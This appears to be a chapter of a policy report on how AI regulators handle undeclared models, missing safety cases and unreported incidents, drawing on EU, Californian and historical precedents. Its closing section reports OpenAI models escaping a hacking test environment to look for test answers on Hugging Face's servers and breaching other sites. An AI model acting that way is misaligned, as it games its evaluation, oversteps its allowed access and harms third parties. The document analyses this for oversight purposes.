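A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to do the job almost certainly profiles them, so its seller can't avoid the rules by calling the ranking "preparatory". Software that sorts applications by file format, by contrast, performs a narrow procedural task.

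No authority has to approve the exemption. Article 6(4) requires the provider to write down its assessment before the system goes on sale and to give that assessment to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database.

Registration costs about €100 per company, or roughly 2.5 hours of work, according to a European Commission estimate cited in CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. Complying with the whole Act costs far more. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first estimated a maximum of €10,000 per company and later said that some costs could be higher. On the first estimate, a provider that wrongly claims the exemption saves up to €9,900, and one that also doesn't register saves another €100. Few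 companies would break the law to save €100, but a provider with a weak claim has a stronger reason not to register, because an entry in the database might prompt an authority to ask for the assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers had themselves declared exempt. The final text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the registration duty, although some commentary from the time of the proposal still describes the abolition as part of the Omnibus. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. They must still give their contact details, the system's name and purpose, the condition in Article 6(3) that they rely on, and whether the system is on the market.

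Supporters of abolishing the form argued that it wasted time. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* welcomed the proposal as relief for "a vast number of businesses" from a disproportionate burden, on the grounds that exempt systems don't pose a significant risk. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA also supported it. But this argument depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, and the register exists partly so that others can check those classifications.

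The EU's data protection authorities opposed abolition. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argued that it would encourage providers to claim the exemption without thinking critically about whether they qualified, and would make it harder for buyers to investigate a product before using it and for authorities to step in early. The opinion cited the Commission's own estimate that at most 1,485 companies would benefit, which is hard to reconcile with "a vast number". Together they would have saved €148,500 a year, or about 0.03 percent of the €429.5 million that the Commission expected its AI amendments to save.

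Civil society groups warned in epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators* that providers who exempted themselves unseen could undercut responsible ones. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, supported most of the Omnibus but didn't want these classifications to remain purely internal.

The best argument for registration may be that it makes a missing entry evidence of a breach. Suppose an inspector finds a CV-screening product on sale that isn't in the database. The provider has broken a registration duty whether the product is high-risk or exempt, because both kinds must register. Under the Commission's proposal, a missing entry could have meant either a lawful exemption or an evasion. The public can't run this check on police, migration and border systems, because their entries go into a section that only authorities can read.

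The two deletions make the register less useful. The inspector can see that a provider relies on the "preparatory task" condition but not why, and an authority in Portugal can't use the form to identify the exempt systems sold there. Authorities can make up for the first loss by requesting the assessments. If the Commission's estimate is right, there are about 55 companies for each of the 27 member states, so authorities could ask every company.

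Nobody knows yet how well the register will work, because the classification rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that updates its software every week can therefore decide for itself that no update was significant, and the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone.

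### Models above 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

To rebut the presumption, the provider must send arguments with its notification showing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model still counts as one with systemic risk.

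If the Commission learns of a model that nobody notified it about, it may designate the model anyway. It can also designate models on wider criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* says that this panel has 60 independent experts and has already met. The criteria include a model's benchmark results and its number of business users, which outsiders can often estimate without the provider's help.

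A provider that does not notify the Commission loses its best opportunity to argue for an exception. Once the Commission has designated a model on the wider criteria, the provider must wait six months to request a reassessment and must base the request on reasons that have arisen since the decision. An honest provider with a good case therefore has a strong reason to notify.

But the presumption depends on a number that the provider has and the Commission may not. As Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out, providers know whether they have crossed the threshold. An outsider has to estimate it:

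operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed, training took about 1.04 × 10^25 operations and the company had to notify. If they averaged 35 percent, it took about 0.91 × 10^25 and the presumption doesn't apply. Outsiders are unlikely to know the average that precisely, so they can use estimates to identify a company far above the threshold but not one close to it.

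### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin by discussing compliance with the provider in "technical compliance dialogues".

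A provider may have no duty to volunteer its training compute, but once the AI Office formally requests the figure, failing to answer is an offence in itself. A formal request therefore helps establish when silence became an offence, but the office can make one only if it knows which provider to ask.

The Omnibus added a stronger tool for some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the company ignores a formal decision ordering it to provide information, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. The Act provides no such daily charge for unanswered questions about the model itself, which is odd because a single fine doesn't grow the longer the provider stays silent.

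### Providers outside the code of practice

A provider can also stay silent about how it meets its duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers a standard way to explain this, and the European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Refusing to sign an approved code isn't a violation, but a provider that follows neither such a code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signing doesn't prove compliance either, because the Act grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, and only for the duties that standard covers.

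The weakness of this comply-or-explain approach is that the Act sets no deadline for non-signatories to demonstrate their alternative means of compliance. A non-signatory could wait for the Commission to ask, and until then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had a careful alternative or none. The Commission could fix this by setting one deadline for all non-signatories and naming those that miss it.

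### Who decides in the American states

All three state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe must notify the European Commission but falls outside all three state laws.

In each state, the developer is the first to decide whether it has crossed the compute and revenue thresholds. Revenue is easier to verify, because listed companies publish theirs and tax authorities probably know the rest. Compute is harder, partly because the total includes later fine-tuning. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the model crosses the threshold during fine-tuning, perhaps months after its release, and the company doesn't have to announce it.

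| Status in question | Who decides first | Declaration of status | What a missing declaration can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex III system exempt from the high-risk class | Provider | Entry in the EU database | A breach, because high-risk systems must register too |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Provider | Notification within two weeks | The model is below the threshold, or the provider is hiding it |
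| California, frontier or large frontier developer | Developer | None, though a published safety framework implies coverage | The law doesn't cover the company, or the company is ignoring it |
| New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | Developer | Disclosure statement before operating | The company isn't large, or it is operating unlawfully |

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring developers to declare their status, since only large developers must file a disclosure statement and filing one amounts to admitting that they are large. But companies below the thresholds file nothing, so if a developer hasn't filed, the state can't tell whether it is small or is large and breaking the law. The state would have to investigate before it could fine anyone. Both states could make this easier to tell by asking every company that offers its own model to the public for one line on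 its compute and revenue.

### Models in use inside the company

A model that a developer uses only internally is even harder to find, because it has no customers, price list or release date. It may write the company's code, generate training data for the next model or test that model for safety, so a flaw in it could spread before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

It's unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers such models. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and it excludes research and development before that point. The Act's preamble says its duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, and the Commission expects to be notified while a model is still in development. But a company that never intends to offer the model in Europe could argue that it isn't the model's provider.

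Some existing rules do ask about internal use. California has its private risk summaries, and the EU's code asks signatories to describe how they use a model in developing and evaluating other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither specifies what information the developer should give. They propose four groups of disclosures:

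- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to the company's public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of internal computing goes to it
- **Usage:** which tasks it performs, whether it works unsupervised for minutes or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors it, and whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors
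- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves in a worrying way

Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does, so they include any model that does sensitive internal work, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers count only models available exclusively inside the company. Under that narrower definition, a company could remove a model from the category by releasing it, even though the model's access to the training systems had not changed.

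Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. Figures on computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors or push them to speed up, and details of safeguards could help people evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries, delay some disclosures and give the sensitive parts to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. To limit the work, a company could report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that none of this removes the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. That risk is part of *f*, what a company stands to lose from the consequences of an honest declaration, and it is highest for the companies an overseer most needs to hear from.

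Disclosure also can't replace inspection, because developers can't disclose weaknesses they don't know about. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

An overseer can't apply these questions to a model it doesn't know about, so it should first ask developers whether they have any such models. Every quarter, a large developer could list the models it uses internally that are more capable than its best public one, or report that it has none.

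### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, deals with undeclared products by barring them from the market. Before it took effect in 2007, companies could go on selling most older chemicals without safety data, and the authorities had to show there was a problem. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", reversed this. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The deadlines for existing substances ran from 2010 for the largest quantities to 2018 for the smallest.

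The rule got companies to register and submit files on more than 20,000 substances, many of which had little public safety data before. Business customers could ask a supplier for its registration number and go elsewhere if there wasn't one, which helped because the agency didn't have to find every silent company itself.

The quality of the files was much worse. When a registration arrives, the agency checks that it is complete but not whether the data are any good. If the company hears nothing for three weeks, it may start selling. In 2018 the agency examined 286 files in more depth and found important safety information missing from 211 of them (74 percent). It had picked files that looked likely to matter, so the share across all files may well have been lower. But these companies had passed the completeness check, and they could usually keep selling while they filled the gaps, which often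 took years.

To avoid a new animal test, a company may use results from a similar chemical if it explains why they apply. Poor explanations were a common weakness. An AI developer could similarly cite safety tests on last year's model. This would sometimes be reasonable, but someone would have to read the developer's explanation to tell.

REACH originally required the agency to check at least 5 percent of files in depth, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20 percent. An AI register needs a similar quota from the start. The shortened EU form for exempt systems contains little to judge, and software can confirm only that the provider has filled it in. If the regulator read a random fifth of the underlying assessments and suspended the entries of providers that couldn't support their claims, other providers would have a reason to write better assessments.

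### Reporting what nobody could look for

Even a well-run register contains only what people declare, so checking those entries reveals very little about what they leave out. In Iraq, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been checking declared nuclear material and had reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they had been visiting.

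In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country provides more information and lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. The agency's yearly conclusion now covers all of a country's nuclear material only if the protocol is in force there and a wide evaluation has found no signs of undeclared activity. A little over 70 countries qualify. For countries without the protocol, and those where the evaluation is still under way, the conclusion covers only declared material. The agency says it can't draw any conclusion about the few countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but never brought the required inspection agreement into force.

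An AI overseer could copy this wording almost directly.

| What the overseer could examine | What it can honestly report |
|---|---|
| Computing records, internal model lists and staff, with freedom to follow up | "We found no sign of undeclared models, and all the developer's models met the rules" |
| Only the documents that the developer sent | "The models that the developer declared met the rules" |
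| Nothing | "We can draw no conclusion about this developer" |

As with empty incident records, a clean result is stronger evidence if the overseer was likely to find any problem that existed. If one developer in ten is hiding a powerful model, a pass from an overseer who would find it 80 percent of the time lowers the chance that a given developer is hiding one from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the overseer would find it only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 9 percent. A reader who sees "no violations found" in both reports would treat them as equally reassuring.

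A country that declines the Additional Protocol hasn't broken a rule, because the protocol is voluntary, and the agency doesn't say that it has. But others can act on the difference in the agency's wording. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agreed to make the protocol a general condition for selling technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, with an allowance for countries in certain regional inspection arrangements. Government buyers of AI could similarly require the widest of the three conclusions for sensitive contracts, which would give developers a commercial reason to let an overseer look for what they hadn't declared.

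## Missing safety cases and risk assessments

An overseer who knows that a model exists, and which rules cover it, still needs evidence that it is safe. Developers supply this evidence in a safety case or a shorter risk assessment. The document may be missing, late, or changed after publication without announcement.

### No accepted safety case, no operation

On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump. The day shift had removed a safety valve from the pump's pipework for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate, but the night shift never received the permit recording this. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded, and 167 people died.

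Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator be required to submit a safety case, and regulations of 1992 made acceptance of the case a condition of operating. Under the current version, the operator of a new production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting work, and commits a crime if it starts before the regulator has accepted the case. The operator must also follow the procedures described in the case, review the whole case at least every five years, and get the regulator's acceptance again before making a material change.

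An operator that doesn't submit a safety case can't lawfully pump oil. If its platform would produce 20,000 barrels a day at $70 a barrel, six months of silence costs it about $255 million in sales. This is *D* in the earlier notation, the cost of silence that doesn't depend on anyone finding out what the silent party knew. By contrast, California's maximum penalty for a missing AI risk summary is $1 million.

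Acceptance means the regulator thinks the operator's approach could control the risks if the operator follows it. It doesn't guarantee that the platform is safe. Britain has had no platform disaster on this scale since, but the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and rewrote other rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much safety cases contributed.

### A safety case that proved little

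In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years, with another company as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

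The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer this at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. An overseer who checked only that a safety case existed would have passed the aircraft.

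Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written with the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors wouldn't start from the conclusion. Safety engineers have since developed the concept of a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim might be false, which the author has to rule out with evidence. If a developer claims that a model can't leave its test environment, a reviewer might list as defeaters an unknown software flaw, a badly configured network and a test that was too short. Offshore inspectors visit platforms to check a sample of what the operator has written. A drafter could add a simpler rule that any unresolved hazard counts as a missing part of the document.

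OpenAI has proposed something similar for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in each case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The heads of research, safety and science then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. This would be an entry bar that applies earlier than a bar on release, but the company runs it and can abolish it.

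The published documents are still thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies for managing severe risks. The median score was 16 percent for risk identification and 17 percent for risk analysis and evaluation.

### What California and the EU require

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice requires a safety case in the offshore sense, though the code comes closer because developers must justify their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

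| | California SB 53, large frontier developers | EU code of practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with a yearly review | Sent to the AI Office within five business days of adoption |
| Material change to the framework | New text and a justification published within 30 days | Update and changelog sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| Assessment of a new model | Summary published at or before release | Full report sent to the AI Office by the time of release |
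| Assessment of internal use | Summary of any assessment sent to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No separate report |
| If the document is missing | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | The Commission can demand it, fine the provider under the AI Act and, in serious cases, seek the model's withdrawal |

The code sensibly allows a signatory acting in good faith to send its model report up to 15 business days after release, provided it sends an interim version on time. This gives the AI Office something to read and lets it distinguish a signatory that is late with its final report from one that has sent nothing.

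A missing assessment does not automatically stop a release in either place. Someone has to notice that it is missing, decide that this breaks a rule and act, while customers are already using the model.

### The Astra allegation

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published its required framework in May. It describes risk tiers from one to three and covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. But OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

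OpenAI had assessed these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under that framework, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The Midas Project complains that the older policy has no category for loss of control, so the public got no assessment of that risk under either document.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

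Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the wording of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not plainly promise to publish a tier for every model. It called its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defined no tiers for that risk, so the allegation of a broken promise is weak there.

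The case is much stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it should have had details to publish. If it didn't, it would need to explain why an estimate wasn't appropriate or practicable for a model it had just rated Critical in another category. OpenAI could argue that its older policy covers AI self-improvement, the only part of the loss-of-control tiers that the newer framework doesn't call exploratory.

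A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

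A company that writes the rules it must follow gains from ambiguity, since it can later choose the easier reading. In contract disputes, courts often address this problem by reading an unclear term against the party that drafted it, particularly in insurance policies. An AI statute could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, at least when deciding whether a developer must produce a document. The principle would be harder to apply to fines, because courts are reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule.

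California did sue OpenAI, but mainly over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but it relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million available for a single violation of SB 53. No public action over the missing tiers appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the Midas Project's claim about them remains an allegation.

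### A duty that rewards not looking

OpenAI at least had a framework that mentioned loss of control, but a developer can also avoid having anything to disclose by never assessing its risks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a reporting duty starts only when a company assesses risk, and the law sets no minimum requirements for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. SB 53's duty to summarize "any assessment" of the risks of internal use is a duty of this kind.

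Suppose a developer is considering a test of whether its internal coding model could sabotage safety research. The test costs $300,000, and the chance to fix flaws early is worth $500,000 on average. The test has a 20 percent chance of finding something serious.

1. With no reporting duty, the test is worth $200,000 to the company after costs, so it runs the test.
2. Now the law requires a report on any test the company runs, and reporting a serious result would cost $2 million in investigations and delays. That adds an expected cost of 20 percent of $2 million, or $400,000. The test now loses $200,000, and the company skips it.

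Because of the reporting duty, the company does not run a test it would otherwise have run for its own benefit. A larger fine for failing to report would not help, because a company that never runs the test has nothing to report and can truthfully say it has no evidence.

Requiring only "an assessment" doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company could run a shallow test for $50,000 that has a 2 percent chance of finding something serious and a tenth of the thorough test's benefits. It would lose $40,000 on the shallow test and $200,000 on the thorough one, so it would choose the shallow test. The law therefore has to specify what a test must cover and how hard the testers must try, which is why Arnold and Llerena ask for mandatory minimum requirements.

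They also suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. In the example, the company would run the thorough test voluntarily if this cut the cost of reporting a serious result to below $1 million. They favour periodic reports too, citing METR and other evaluators, who argue that tying assessments to a launch encourages companies to rush.

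American chemicals law had this problem decades ago. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately, but the act required no basic set of safety tests before a chemical went on sale. In the early 1990s the agency offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000 of them. These reports covered only risks that companies had found and not disclosed, and nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run.

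SB 53 partly addresses missing risk assessments. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and then to do what they described, so they can't lawfully skip a test they promised to run. But each developer writes its own commitments and can make them vague from the start or weaken them later.

### Revisions that nobody announced

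Developers often revise their frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that, without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this change developers disclose. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and everything each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from six of those companies and Naver, a South Korean company, tracing 710 commitments in all.

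A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For example, if a framework used to require two outside tests and now requires one, "We now require one outside test instead of two" announces the change, while "We updated our approach to outside testing" announces it only partially. The change is silent if the explanation never mentions outside testing.

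Eight of the pairs came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers failed to identify 252 of the changes (64 percent) under a strict standard, which treats partial announcements as silent, and 118 (30 percent) under a lenient standard, which treats only complete omissions as silent. So for about a third of all changes, the developer named the general topic but not the specific change.

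Across all 12 pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. When it dropped the number in a revision, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

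Developers also replaced nine files under the same address or version label without marking the replacements as new, and two of these materially changed a commitment. Two people could therefore have different documents with the same name and date.

The headline figures exclude xAI, which published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Zhu gives xAI no rate because the measure compares a revision with the developer's account of it. The exclusion is defensible as measurement, but a ranking of developers by this rate would omit the one that explained none of its revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent raises the strict figure from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient one from 30 to 43 percent.

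The exact percentages are uncertain. An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded independently. Other Claude models served as checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether developers had announced them, where agreement for two of the models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. On a sample of 50 commitments, the two models found strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent from Zhu's codes, so another coder would probably change the size of the result but not its direction. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments has a larger effect, lowering the strict rate to 49 percent.

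SB 53 has not visibly helped. The strict rate was 60 percent for revisions before January 2026, when the law took effect, and 67 percent afterwards, but there were so few revisions that the difference may mean nothing. The law requires a justification for revisions, but developers can give one in general terms without saying what changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which marks every edit, would meet this requirement. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but not for its largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard. For one revision that it did redline, the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose missed two.

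In a redline, a developer can bury one important deletion among hundreds of punctuation fixes. A duty to list changes still needs a default for those the developer doesn't list, and the natural default is that they don't take effect. If a developer drops its promise of outside testing without listing the change, the attorney general could hold it to the old promise until it lists the change. US contract law offers some support for this default. In 2007, a federal appeals court held that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website.

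### Trial results that never arrived

A duty to publish can fail even when anyone can see who has broken it. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing the main measurements. The maximum fine is $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, so a sponsor that posts results a year late could owe $3.65 million.

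DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due and reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of them and, counting late postings, for 64 percent. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research and runs the register, did little better with the trials it funded. Federal auditors looked at 72 of these and found in 2022 that results from 35 were late or missing, and that the agency had continued to fund the researchers responsible.

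The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose the fines. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and had sent only a handful by the mid-2020s. It appears never to have collected a fine. In the cost comparison, *p* was the chance of detection, which is close to 100 percent for overdue trial results because outside researchers list them on a website. But a sponsor cares about the chance of having to pay, which has been about zero.

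The FDA's gentler step, a preliminary warning letter, has worked better, although the agency didn't send many. Most sponsors that received one then filed their results, which suggests that many had forgotten or had given the task a low priority.

Medical journals achieved more with a default rule that needed no prosecutor. In 2004 the editors of several leading journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 in May 2005 to about 23,000 that October. Researchers want to publish, and the editors could check for a registration number in seconds and lost nothing by refusing a paper. But the rule covered only registration, not the reporting of results. Once a journal has accepted a paper, or a sponsor has decided that a disappointing trial isn't worth writing up, the editors have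 nothing left to withhold, and whether the results are reported depends on the law.

### Three ways to treat the gap

An AI overseer that finds an assessment missing could stop the release, presume that the risk is unacceptable, or publish the developer's name on a list.

| | Entry bar | Presumption of unacceptable risk | Published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the document is missing | The model may not launch | The model counts as being in the highest risk tier, with the limits that go with it | The model launches and the gap is public |
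| What the overseer needs | Power to stop a launch, and staff to read the documents | Written limits for the highest tier, and a way to check them | A record of which documents are due |
| Cost to an honest developer | Waiting for a decision | Limits on a model that may be safe | Embarrassment over a clerical lapse |
| Likely failure | Thin documents that nobody has time to reject | Limits too vague to restrict anything | Readers who don't care |

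An entry bar would have kept OpenAI from releasing Astra until it produced an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had a model ready to sell and would probably have written the assessment quickly, though possibly not well. The main difficulty is timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September, so a six-month review like the offshore one would have taken longer than GPT-5.6 spent as the company's newest model. A bar for AI would need a much shorter review, or would have to apply before training, when the developer has months of work ahead anyway.

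Under a presumption, Astra would have counted at launch as a tier 3 model for loss of control, the highest tier, until OpenAI showed that it belonged lower. OpenAI writes in its framework that it has already treated some models as crossing a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The presumption would extend the same caution to a category that the company hadn't publicly assessed. But the framework describes safeguards only in general terms and doesn't tie specific ones to each tier, so the presumption would change little in practice. A regulator would first have to decide what a tier 3 model may not do, for example run unsupervised for more than an hour or change its own training code.

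An official public list of missing safety assessments would have recorded that OpenAI published no loss-of-control assessment for three releases. The Midas Project has in effect made such a list, but an official one would carry more weight and could include the developer's reply. It would be cheap, need little new legal power and do modest harm if it were wrong. Its effect would depend on whether buyers, investors or journalists acted on it. The list of American clinical trials with overdue results has been public for years, and many sponsors have stayed on it.

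A bar makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as when a developer releases model weights or rates its own model Critical. The list suits late summaries and unexplained revisions, where the missing document is one of many sources. The presumption suits cases between these two, but only for developers whose tiers have real limits attached.

Legislatures have so far preferred the milder options. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Yet the federal government has used something close to an entry bar without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect stopped Anthropic from freely deploying its Mythos-class models and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI's *A Federal Framework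 for Governing Frontier AI* describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. Unlike offshore operators, developers facing an informal hold don't know in advance what their safety case must contain or who will read it, so the hold gives them little reason to prepare a good one before anyone asks.

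## Incidents that nobody reports

Unlike a missing safety assessment, a missing incident report usually leaves no trace. One serious incident became known anyway in July 2026, and no state reporting law clearly covered it.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had broken in. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, and they had escaped from the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

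OpenAI had missed several signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months, so even the company didn't know how many incidents it had had.

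At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, so the public can't easily tell a developer that has filed ten reports from one that has filed none.

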